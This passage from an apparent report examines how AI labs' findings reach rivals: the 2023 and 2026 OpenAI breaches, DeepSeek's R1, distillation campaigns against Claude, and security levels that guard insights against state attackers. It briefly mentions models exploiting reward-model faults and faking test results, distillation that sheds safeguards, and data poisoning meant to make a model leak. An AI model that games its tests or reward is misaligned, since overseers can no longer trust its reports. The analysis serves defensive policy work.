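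At the latest hearing, on 24 November, Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that, for the moment, the case before him was not about spying, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The week before, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that the engineer had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Yet at the hearing a prosecutor, Nick Parker, said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. Both statements can be true, because having secret material on a computer doesn't by itself prove the intent that a theft charge requires. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for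 a delay.

### How the two exposures compare

The 2023 forum was probably the better source of technical findings. Employees discussed the technology itself there, so an intruder could have read how a method worked and what problems it had. Executives are more likely to hear conclusions, such as that a model failed a test and its release should wait. In describing the 2026 recordings, prosecutors mentioned OpenAI's partnerships and "capabilities". Information about capabilities could include results on how dangerous a model is, but no published account of the filings mentions a safety finding. Alfozan's alleged searches about Humain and the Saudi ministry suggest more interest in OpenAI's business dealings than in its research.

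It is unknown how long the 2023 hacker went unnoticed. In 2026, OpenAI seems to have missed several weeks of recording before a routine check turned up a device installed about two days earlier. The complaint dates that installation to the end of September, so if prosecutors are right that the recordings came from throughout the month, most of them must predate it. Antena 3 attributes the recordings to a device in the conference room. The person who installed the known device may have installed it before, or used another one.

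OpenAI was much more open about the 2026 case. It referred the matter to the FBI and posted about it on X within about two weeks of finding the device, whereas in 2023 it had told only its staff. This may be partly because in 2026 it had a suspect, whose arrest would have become public anyway. In 2023 it could keep quiet, and the public learned of the breach only because two people talked to a newspaper. There may be other breaches that nobody has disclosed.

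The company's assurances in the two cases were similar, however. In 2023 its executives took comfort that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. In 2026 OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Such a statement can be accurate even if someone has recorded dozens of meetings. Neither assurance covered employees' discussions of their research, where a new safety finding would be.

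Neither case establishes that a foreign state obtained anything. OpenAI's executives believed that no state was behind the 2023 intrusion, but no outside agency is known to have checked. The FBI did investigate the 2026 case. It has so far produced evidence of contacts with Saudi officials, but no public evidence of a transfer to them. People who argue for withholding findings also usually have other rivals in mind, and the Saudi officials were meeting OpenAI openly. The cases are stronger evidence about OpenAI's defences. A hacker whom the company believed was a private individual got into its internal discussions, and, if the allegations are true, so did an engineer with a $24 device. An intelligence service would have more money and patience, and better equipment.

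### Why talk can carry a finding but not a model

Nobody could have taken a model from either the forum or the conference room. GPT-3 consists of 175 billion learned numbers, called weights, which fill about 350 gigabytes at a common storage size of two bytes each. Reading them aloud at one per second would take more than 5,500 years. By comparison, 160 hours of speech at 150 words a minute is about 1.4 million words, or less than 10 megabytes of text. A thief would also need essentially all of the weights, because half of them would not run as a model.

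A finding can be short because the listener already knows most of what is needed to use it. The central idea of RLHF, training a model on people's rankings of its answers, fits in a sentence. That sentence is useless to someone who has never trained a language model, but a team that already trains large models could start work on it the next day. The team would still have to hire raters and settle many details by trial and error, but knowing that the method works would save it from testing many alternatives that don't.

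News of a failure can be just as useful. If a researcher says that her team spent six months on a safeguard and then found an easy way around it, a rival who hears this can avoid repeating the work. Companies rarely publish such results, so conversation may be the only way to learn of them.

Some findings are easier to retell than others. A test result may need only one sentence, such as that a model helped with a dangerous task in three out of ten attempts. The main cause of an incident may take a few minutes to explain, and an attacker could use the explanation until the flaw is fixed. A safeguard that depends on thousands of lines of code is harder to describe, but a remark about its weak point might be enough for someone to defeat it. A discovery about one model's internal workings may be of little use to anyone without that model's weights.

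Overheard talk is also less reliable than a finished report. Researchers guess, exaggerate and change their minds, and a person listening to a recording can't ask them what they meant. An employee who explains a finding in person can answer such questions. Ding and Yuan's pitch to Sinovation failed for lack of technical detail, and a rival that heard only part of a discussion might also have too little detail.

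Listening to 160 hours of recorded meetings used to take one person four 40-hour weeks. Transcription software now turns the recordings into text that anyone can search in seconds for the name of a model or the word "failed". A forum is already searchable text, so an intruder who copies it gets months of discussion, along with the dates and the names of the people who know most about each subject.

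## What rivals learn from released models and their own research

Stricter vetting of employees would not stop a rival from studying an American laboratory's products or doing the same research itself. A company that sells access to a model also cannot keep the model's answers secret.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a type of OpenAI model whose training method OpenAI had not published. A year later, American laboratories accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of training their models on American models' answers. DeepSeek's model is relevant mostly to what rivals can discover on their own, and the later accusations mostly to what they can learn from using a released model.

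### OpenAI's unpublished reasoning method

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, where it can notice a mistake and try another approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model, describes the training only in general terms. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning, and the results kept improving as it used more computing power for training and as the model took longer on each question. The announcement doesn't name the algorithm or explain how OpenAI chose the training questions and scored the answers.

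OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. It wanted to be able to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for behavior such as manipulating a user, but it also cited "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

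The method was partly a safety finding. OpenAI reported that teaching the model its safety rules, and how to reason about them, made it much harder to trick into giving harmful answers. On one test of this, o1-preview scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published this result immediately but withheld the details of the method.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. According to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company started from an ordinary language model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for following the required format, but nothing for the reasoning in between. An algorithm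 called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for one answer, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

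After 10,400 rounds of this training, the model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples at this stage, yet its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work.

This version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on a larger selection of good answers and finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour. In the paper, DeepSeek gives many of the exact settings and reports some of the problems. For instance, it chose not to use a reward model, like the one in RLHF, on the reasoning tasks, because it had found that a language model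 learns to exploit the reward model's faults. The company also released R1 itself for anyone to download.

R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1. It also did better in programming contests, but worse on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 77.3%). Each company tested its own model, so small differences mean little, but the two models were close in ability.

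### Whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs

When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The article also reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood stated outright that DeepSeek had created R1 this way, and cited the company's own paper to show that it had used external data.

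DeepSeek admits less than that about OpenAI's outputs. In an appendix to the paper, it acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the underlying model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not include such text intentionally, but this denial covers only the training of the underlying model, not every later stage. Outsiders can't check the denial because DeepSeek has not published the training data.

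OpenAI's outputs may therefore have improved R1, but they don't explain well how DeepSeek found the method. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from the product. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning required questions with checkable answers and did not need another model's solutions. Most of the ideas behind the method were already public. Researchers had published work on chains of thought in 2022, OpenAI had described RLHF in the same year, and DeepSeek's own staff had proposed GRPO in 2024. DeepSeek still had to find out that reinforcement learning on checkable questions would work so well on a large model, but OpenAI had already announced that something similar did.

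If DeepSeek did copy from OpenAI, OpenAI could try to block the accounts responsible. It has no comparable defence against a competent team that reads the same literature and reaches the same result, and it can't decide when that team will publish. Once DeepSeek released its paper, any developer could use the method, whatever OpenAI did.

### Why four months is not a general rate

About four months passed between the releases of o1-preview and R1. That gap is only a rough estimate of how long OpenAI's unpublished method gave it an advantage, and one case is not enough to show how long such advantages usually last.

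OpenAI must have had the method before it had a product to release, so its advantage lasted longer than four months, though how much longer is not public. DeepSeek may have begun work on reasoning before September 2024, in which case the announcement prompted less of its research than the dates suggest. R1 shows that DeepSeek found a way to build a comparable model, but it is unclear how similar its method is to OpenAI's.

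The case is also famous because DeepSeek caught up quickly. Outsiders have no reason to know about a method that a laboratory has kept to itself for three years, so the known cases probably make rediscovery look faster than it usually is. Every developer also wanted reasoning ability, and OpenAI had announced that it was possible and published scores for others to aim at. If a laboratory quietly discovers a flaw in its own monitoring software, rivals have no such target and little reason to look for the flaw.

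### How distillation works

To distil a model, the teacher, a developer uses its answers to train a model of its own, the student. The developer writes many prompts on what it wants the student to learn, such as fixing faulty code, and sends them to the teacher. It collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to produce similar answers to the same prompts. If the prompts are varied enough, the student also improves on tasks they did not include.

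The teacher can also score several answers written by the student, and the developer uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The teacher replaces the reward model used in RLHF, so the developer does not have to pay people to rank answers.

Companies openly distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, notes that many academics also distil commercial models for research, and that the AI companies mostly accept this. The companies object when a competitor distils their models to build a rival product, which their terms of service forbid.

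### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House select committee on China. According to The News, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions by using intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Google reported similar attempts to extract abilities from Gemini.

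The most detailed account came on 23 February in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't offer its model, Claude, in China. It said that three Chinese companies had nevertheless used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the traffic to the companies as follows:

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence Anthropic described |
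|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools | technical data on the requests; timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | data on the requests that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies | data on the requests that led to specific researchers |

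Anthropic also used internet addresses to identify the companies, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to switch in such a coordinated way.

This evidence is fairly specific, and Toner says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports chip export controls, which it says the campaigns undermine. The count of 16 million covers exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation, and doesn't measure how many of the answers were used to train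 a finished model.

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusations. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. When Americans later accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026, China's commerce ministry denied that any Chinese company had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of a double standard, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

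The charge of a double standard has some merit. American laboratories trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. But neither point refutes the claim that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts.

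Disclosing the campaigns did not end them. Anthropic said in February that it was improving its detection and account checks. In June it told two senators that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 640,000 a day, and the total is more than that of the three earlier campaigns combined. Developers can also avoid opening accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have bought logs of legitimate customers' conversations, which an American laboratory can hardly distinguish from normal use.

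### How much copying yields

Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that developers can't steal a whole model through distillation. It can shorten or replace some stages of building one, mainly by supplying training data, but the developer still needs a base model, chips and engineers. She said it was unclear from public information how much distillation helps Chinese developers, but she thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She gave at least as much weight to other factors, including Chinese developers' own research and other kinds of theft, and warned against policies that treat all Chinese progress as stolen.

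Just Security takes a harder line, calling for escalating sanctions on the companies. It argues that the disclosures show China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone, but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a campaign adds. The gain, it says, probably varies with the skill being copied and how well the developer can use the data. Anthropic went further and attributed the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress "in significant part" to abilities extracted from American models, but its post gives no measurement to support this.

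The American government later gave distillation more importance than Toner had. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called it the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy for building models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies may know things that Toner did not. But a technique can be central to a company's strategy and still account for only part of its results, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

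The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a rival gains from them. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, its alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of that amount. But later stages of training, such as RLHF, need much less data, and DeepSeek used only thousands of examples to make R1's reasoning readable. A small set of excellent answers can therefore help more than millions of mediocre ones.

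Uncertain dates also limit what the 2026 disclosures can prove about R1. Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's traffic, and R1 was a year old when Anthropic published its disclosure. The three agencies date the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, which would include the months before R1's release, but MeriTalk's summary gives that date for all six accused companies, without a separate date for DeepSeek.

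### What a model's answers reveal and hide

Anyone with access to a model can learn what it does well and what it refuses to do by testing it. A rival could send it a thousand dangerous requests, record which ones it refuses and work out roughly where its developer set the limits. The tone and layout of its answers are even easier to copy. If the laboratory has found that its released model gives out dangerous information when a user phrases a request as fiction, a rival or anyone else can find the same fault by trying such requests.

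A model's answers reveal much less about how its developer trained it to behave this way. When training R1, DeepSeek replaced one of the models used in its calculations every 400 steps, and it limited how far a single update could change the model. Guo and colleagues report that setting this limit too low made the model worse, while setting it too high could make training unstable. Outsiders know these settings only because DeepSeek published them, since nobody could have worked them out by talking to R1. Talking to a model would not reveal its developer's failed experiments either, because the developer normally leaves them out of the product.

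A rival can run its own tests on a released model, but it can't reproduce all of a laboratory's internal tests. Laboratories also test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off to see what the model could do if someone removed them. Customers never get access to those versions. They also can't learn from a model's answers that an earlier version misbehaved during training, or which alarm failed when it did.

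A rival can sometimes get the benefit of a secret method without learning the method itself. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Claude's grades reflect how Anthropic trained it to recognize a good answer, so a model trained on those grades acquires some of the same judgement.

Hiding a model's chain of thought only partly protects it. Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led to them, and that Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The reconstructed reasoning may differ from the original but can still be good training material. OpenAI told Congress that Chinese developers had since moved beyond copying reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine generated data, large-scale data cleaning and reinforcement learning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial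 intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

So distillation is a serious threat to a laboratory's lead in abilities but a weak way to obtain most safety findings. Toner's testimony suggests why this weakness may not matter much to a rival. She lists information that she thinks laboratories should share, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals they train models to pursue and their reasons for believing their precautions are adequate. She observes that this list barely overlaps with their trade secrets, such as model designs, training recipes and datasets. Some items would still be sensitive, and she would send test results on cyberattacks or weapons to the government instead of publishing them. But many of the findings that are hardest to learn from a model's answers would do little to help a competitor build a better model. A new training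 method would help, but R1 shows that a competitor may find one for itself.

### Why abilities can spread without safeguards

A student model learns only from the examples its developer collects. The campaigns that Anthropic described concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. Claude has no reason to refuse ordinary requests for these, so its answers contain few refusals. If Claude does refuse, a developer that wants useful answers will probably delete the refusal. The student model can therefore get much better at programming without learning which programming requests to refuse.

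Some safeguards are outside the model, so distillation doesn't copy them. A laboratory may run separate software that blocks dangerous requests, and it can ban customers who keep making them. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek rate R1's safety as moderate when the model runs alone, about the same as GPT-4o's, and as superior when DeepSeek's external risk controls are also running. People who download the model don't automatically get those controls, and the researchers warn that users can retrain it in ways that weaken its built-in protections.

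Anthropic claims that distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, but it reports no test of this. Just Security says that academic and industry research suggests the same. Axios reports in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar claim in an April 2026 memo, though he was also concerned with keeping models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

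A developer can avoid this loss by adding its own safety training, as DeepSeek did for R1 with 106,000 prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. It could also deliberately collect a teacher model's refusals. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek can copy restrictions from another model when it wants them.

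A laboratory that sells access to its model but withholds its safety methods may let AI abilities spread faster than the means of controlling them. People who share RAND's fear that China's military would adopt AI faster if it were more reliable might accept this. It makes less sense for people who mainly fear an accident or a terrorist with a downloaded model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

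Estimates of China's overall lag vary. Just Security puts it at about seven months on average since 2023. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in mid-2026 Sacks, by then out of the White House, gave the United States a lead of six to nine months. The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely closed the gap in quality. The article also describes excitement over GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model that appeared to match one of Anthropic's recent models at carrying out tasks on its own. Sceptics replied that good test scores don't prove China has solved its shortage of advanced chips.

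These estimates partly measure different things. An average since 2023 can hide the fact that the gap has recently narrowed, and a comparison of released models leaves out the models each side keeps private. When the Axios article appeared, the American government was still debating how Anthropic should release its two newest models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might also have very good unreleased models.

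Even an exact figure for the lag would not measure how quickly safety findings spread. A Chinese model might be seven months behind because its developer lacked a method, or because the developer knew the method but had to wait for enough chips to use it. In the second case, the finding might have reached the developer within a week. A developer can also catch up through its own work, without learning anything from an American laboratory.

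A method for making models refuse dangerous requests may not raise a model's score on a mathematics test, and an analysis of a security incident certainly won't. Such scores can make a Chinese laboratory look seven months behind or level, but they don't show whether it knows about the method or the analysis. Testing its models' safety wouldn't show this reliably either, since a developer may know how to make a model refuse more requests but decide that its customers would dislike the result.

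Competition also pushes developers towards some findings much more than others. Every developer wants better reasoning, so many teams will pursue it as soon as one shows that it is possible. Far fewer will look for an unusual failure that another company saw once in an internal test. Rivals may find it only when their own models fail in the same way, which could happen within weeks or never.

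## The security level needed to keep a finding from a state

If a rival state can't learn a finding from a laboratory's products and its own researchers haven't discovered it, the state would have to steal it. Its chances depend on how well the laboratory guards the finding. Two reports estimate how much protection a laboratory would need to prevent such theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) addresses the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to "algorithmic insights", which are techniques and know-how that improve AI systems and can exist in code, documents, conversations or people's memories.

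Both reports describe five grades of attacker and five levels of protection. A laboratory would need level 4 to stop most routine operations by a leading intelligence service. Level 5 might stop most of such a service's top-priority operations, but the RAND researchers say only that one could "plausibly" claim this. Not publishing a finding doesn't, alone, meet any of the levels.

### Five grades of attacker

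The reports grade operations rather than countries, since a state can spend far more on one target than on another. The grades run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. All the figures are rough upper limits.

| Grade | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited security experience | several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hacking |
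| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or one insider | several months | $1 million | organised cybercrime, industrial espionage, theft by employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | a year | $10 million | routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | the few top priorities of the most capable states |

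An employee who steals from the company counts as OC3. The employee has far fewer resources than a criminal syndicate but already has access, and defending against either takes a similar investment. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 can also rely on a state's legal protection and its ability to intercept communications.

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a laboratory could face one without being among a government's most important targets. In a hypothetical example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a secret training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, far more than the $10 million an OC4 operation might cost. A single safety test result would rarely be worth that much to a rival, but spies who broke in for the recipe could take the test result too.

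The 2026 report lists 44 ways to obtain an insight, 38 of which come from the earlier report on weights. They include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribing staff and tampering with equipment before delivery. The six new ones are:

- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting devices inside it
- drawing employees out in conversation
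- learning from former employees
- corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks information

Nearly all of these exploit what people know, say or display.

Some attacks are easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which hired testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. States use simple methods too. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted listening devices in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. The experts consulted for the 2026 report considered attacks on people the most serious threat. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit an exposed password, a badly configured system or a former employee, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's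 skill.

### Why a finding is harder to guard than a model

RAND started with weights partly because they are easier to protect than a laboratory's other secrets. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a laboratory has a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most employees who use a model don't need to read its weights, and can work through an interface that doesn't allow copying. From the second level of weight protection (WSL2) upwards, the weights stay on servers, not laptops. A model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill in, is much harder to protect because an engineer can remember it and many more people need to know it.

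Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of an insight that affect how hard it is to guard and how much a thief would want it. One is size, since a person can memorise a short idea but has to copy a complicated system. Another is access, because a spy can approach or trick anyone who needs the insight for their work. The medium also matters, because a hacker can copy a document but may have to get a researcher to reveal something nobody has written down. Observability is how much outsiders can infer without breaking in. When OpenAI released a reasoning model, outsiders learned that such models were possible, whereas a subtle change in training may leave no visible trace.

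The other two properties, transferability and shelf life, affect what a stolen insight is worth. An insight transfers well if it works on other companies' models and chips. Its shelf life may be weeks or years. It would make little sense to spend two years building a secure facility for a finding that rivals will probably reach in six months.

Valuable insights are often small, which makes them hard to protect. Someone could learn the idea behind the transformer, the design used in modern language models, by overhearing a phone call. An insight can also exist in several forms at once. If a training method is recorded in code, in a document and in its developers' memories, locking away the document doesn't protect the code or the memories.

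Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival who had stolen RLHF before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, even without obtaining a finished model. The rival would still have needed chips, data and capable engineers to benefit. China's leading developers have all three, though they are short of chips.

### What the five levels require

The levels of protection for insights run from ISL1 to ISL5, and each is aimed at the attacker grade with the same number. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, plus the corresponding measures for weights. From ISL2 upwards, the central principle is compartmentalization, dividing information so that each person can reach only what they need for their work.

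Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the method depends on the choice of training data. If the company has no compartmentalization or basic security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who breaks into any of their accounts gets the recipe.

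ISL1 consists of ordinary security, such as multifactor login, encrypted disks and intrusion detection software. It hardly affects daily work. The company now logs Chen's messages and keeps the recipe in a central repository, but any employee can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs only one employee's password.

ISL2 closes the gaps that opportunistic attackers look for. The company trains its staff in security, manages their phones and laptops centrally, follows a set procedure when someone leaves and protects people who report security problems. This also costs little. Managers start sharing sensitive research only with those who need it, though they rely on habit and judgement rather than software. For example, Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary instead of the full recipe.

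ISL3 formalises these divisions. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the recipe writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques, and monitoring software flags the transfer because the two teams have never exchanged material. The company also screens new employees, monitors its systems for unusual behaviour and restricts copying text or taking screenshots. It bans personal devices and, with rare exceptions, USB drives from sensitive research. The rules will inconvenience employees, but defence contractors already work under similar ones.

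At ISL4, systems that run the most sensitive work have no connection to the internet. Staff discuss the most sensitive insights only in soundproof rooms, and guards check people for drives and papers as they leave secure areas. Each compartment has separate encryption keys, and the operating system tracks any copies of a sensitive file or extracts from it. The company may also plant slightly different versions of a secret to trace a leak. Two people have to approve Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her.

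At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments have no digital link to each other or the outside world. Researchers normally work in only one of them, in buildings that meet US government standards for protecting secret intelligence. They need a government clearance or an equivalent, can't work remotely, and may have to live on site. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She applies through an administrative office, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive. The rules allow no exceptions, even when an important system has failed.

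Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate what any of this would cost, but they warn that laboratories would need years to build the facilities and arrange the clearances for ISL5. They also doubt that a company could reach the top two levels without the government's help.

### Which level would stop a state

ISL3 addresses insiders and criminal groups, not intelligence services. It might defeat a minor state operation and would make a larger one more expensive, but it can't be expected to withstand 100 people working for a year. Someone who wants to keep a finding from China should therefore aim for at least ISL4, and for ISL5 if China's leaders are likely to treat the finding as a top priority.

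Even then, the protection is weaker than the definitions may suggest. ISL4 can "likely" stop "most" standard operations, but a state can try more than once. For illustration, if a laboratory defeated nine out of ten operations and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, after five attempts and 88% after 20. Neither report gives an actual success rate, and real attempts would not be independent, since both sides learn from failures. But the state has to succeed only once, because the laboratory can't take back a finding that the state has learned.

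A lower level of security can still delay a state. If an operation to steal a finding takes a year and the finding is useful for only three months, the laboratory has kept it long enough, unless the state already has an informant on the staff when the laboratory makes the discovery.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that planted employees remain hard to detect at ISL4. Compartments at that level prevent one person from collecting all of the laboratory's insights, but they do not protect the finding the state wants if it is in the planted employee's own compartment.

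### How the levels apply to the Google and OpenAI cases

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, was an insider and therefore an OC3 attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 indictment from his case as an example of the danger from former employees, although he did most of his copying while he still worked at Google. ISL3 includes measures against what he did, such as limits on pasting text and screenshots into applications outside the company's control, which could have blocked his use of Apple Notes. Google's software lost track of the documents because he had stripped out their identifying details, and the file tracking at ISL4 is meant to solve that problem.

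Compartments would have helped less, because his job gave him a reason to read many of the documents. Controls can also fail in practice, as Google's badge alert did. A laboratory could adopt every measure on the ISL3 list and still fail if nobody acts on the warnings.

The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's employee forum resembles the scene in the Slack channel. Many employees could read the discussions, so a hacker who got in could read them too. Need-to-know sharing, as at ISL2, would have reduced what the hacker could see. If OpenAI's executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, the attacker probably ranked well below the grades that describe state operations.

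The recording device in OpenAI's conference room fits the levels less well. If the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan are true, he too was an OC3 insider, and a company at ISL3 should have been able to stop him. But the measures that the 2026 report adds at ISL3 mostly concern computers and documents. Apart from spot checks on staff and workspaces, few of them would reveal a recorder behind a television. A ban on outside devices in secure research areas appears only at ISL4. The other ISL4 measures might not have been enough either, since soundproofing doesn't affect a microphone inside the room, and radio sensors can miss a device that saves to a memory card without transmitting. Searching people at the exit might have caught someone carrying the card out.

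### A two-sentence fix and a large safeguard

The protection a finding gets depends heavily on its form, as two imaginary findings show. In the first, a laboratory has discovered that its model stops faking the results of programming tests if its training includes a few hundred examples in which it admits failure. The examples work only if the model sees them before reinforcement learning begins. The whole finding fits in two sentences. The second is a safeguard, a 40,000-line program that checks requests and answers for help with making weapons. At 40 characters a line, it takes up about 1.6 megabytes.

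At ISL1, an intruder with one employee's password might copy either the fix or the safeguard's code. At ISL2, fewer people can see them. Everyone who trains the laboratory's models may still need to know the fix, but only a few engineers have to read the safeguard's code, because other staff can use the safeguard without seeing how it works.

The difference is greater at ISL3. Nobody can memorise 40,000 lines, so a dishonest engineer has to copy the file. The company has made that harder by blocking USB drives, labelling sensitive files and installing software to monitor for suspicious transfers. But an employee who knows the fix can explain it in conversation, which the software won't record. The company can make her sign a confidentiality agreement and teach her to recognise a spy's questions.

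At ISL4, an agent working on the safeguard would have to get its code past a second person's approval, file tracking and a search at the exit, but an agent on the training team would have the entire fix as soon as he read it. The laboratory can limit his opportunities to pass it on by restricting his travel and requiring him to report his relationships. It could also give employees different versions, with 300 examples in one and 400 in another. If a version turned up elsewhere, the laboratory would know who had leaked it, but the rival would already have the fix.

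ISL5 would make it very difficult to steal the code, but a state would still need only one willing person from the right compartment to get the fix. Clearances, shared housing and travel bans make such a person harder to find and reach, but the person still knows the fix, and employees eventually leave.

The fix is also more useful to a rival developer than the safeguard's code, because it should work on other companies' models, while the code may depend on the laboratory's own systems and need adapting. A hacker or terrorist would prefer the code, because it, or just a remark about its weak point, could show how to get round the safeguard.

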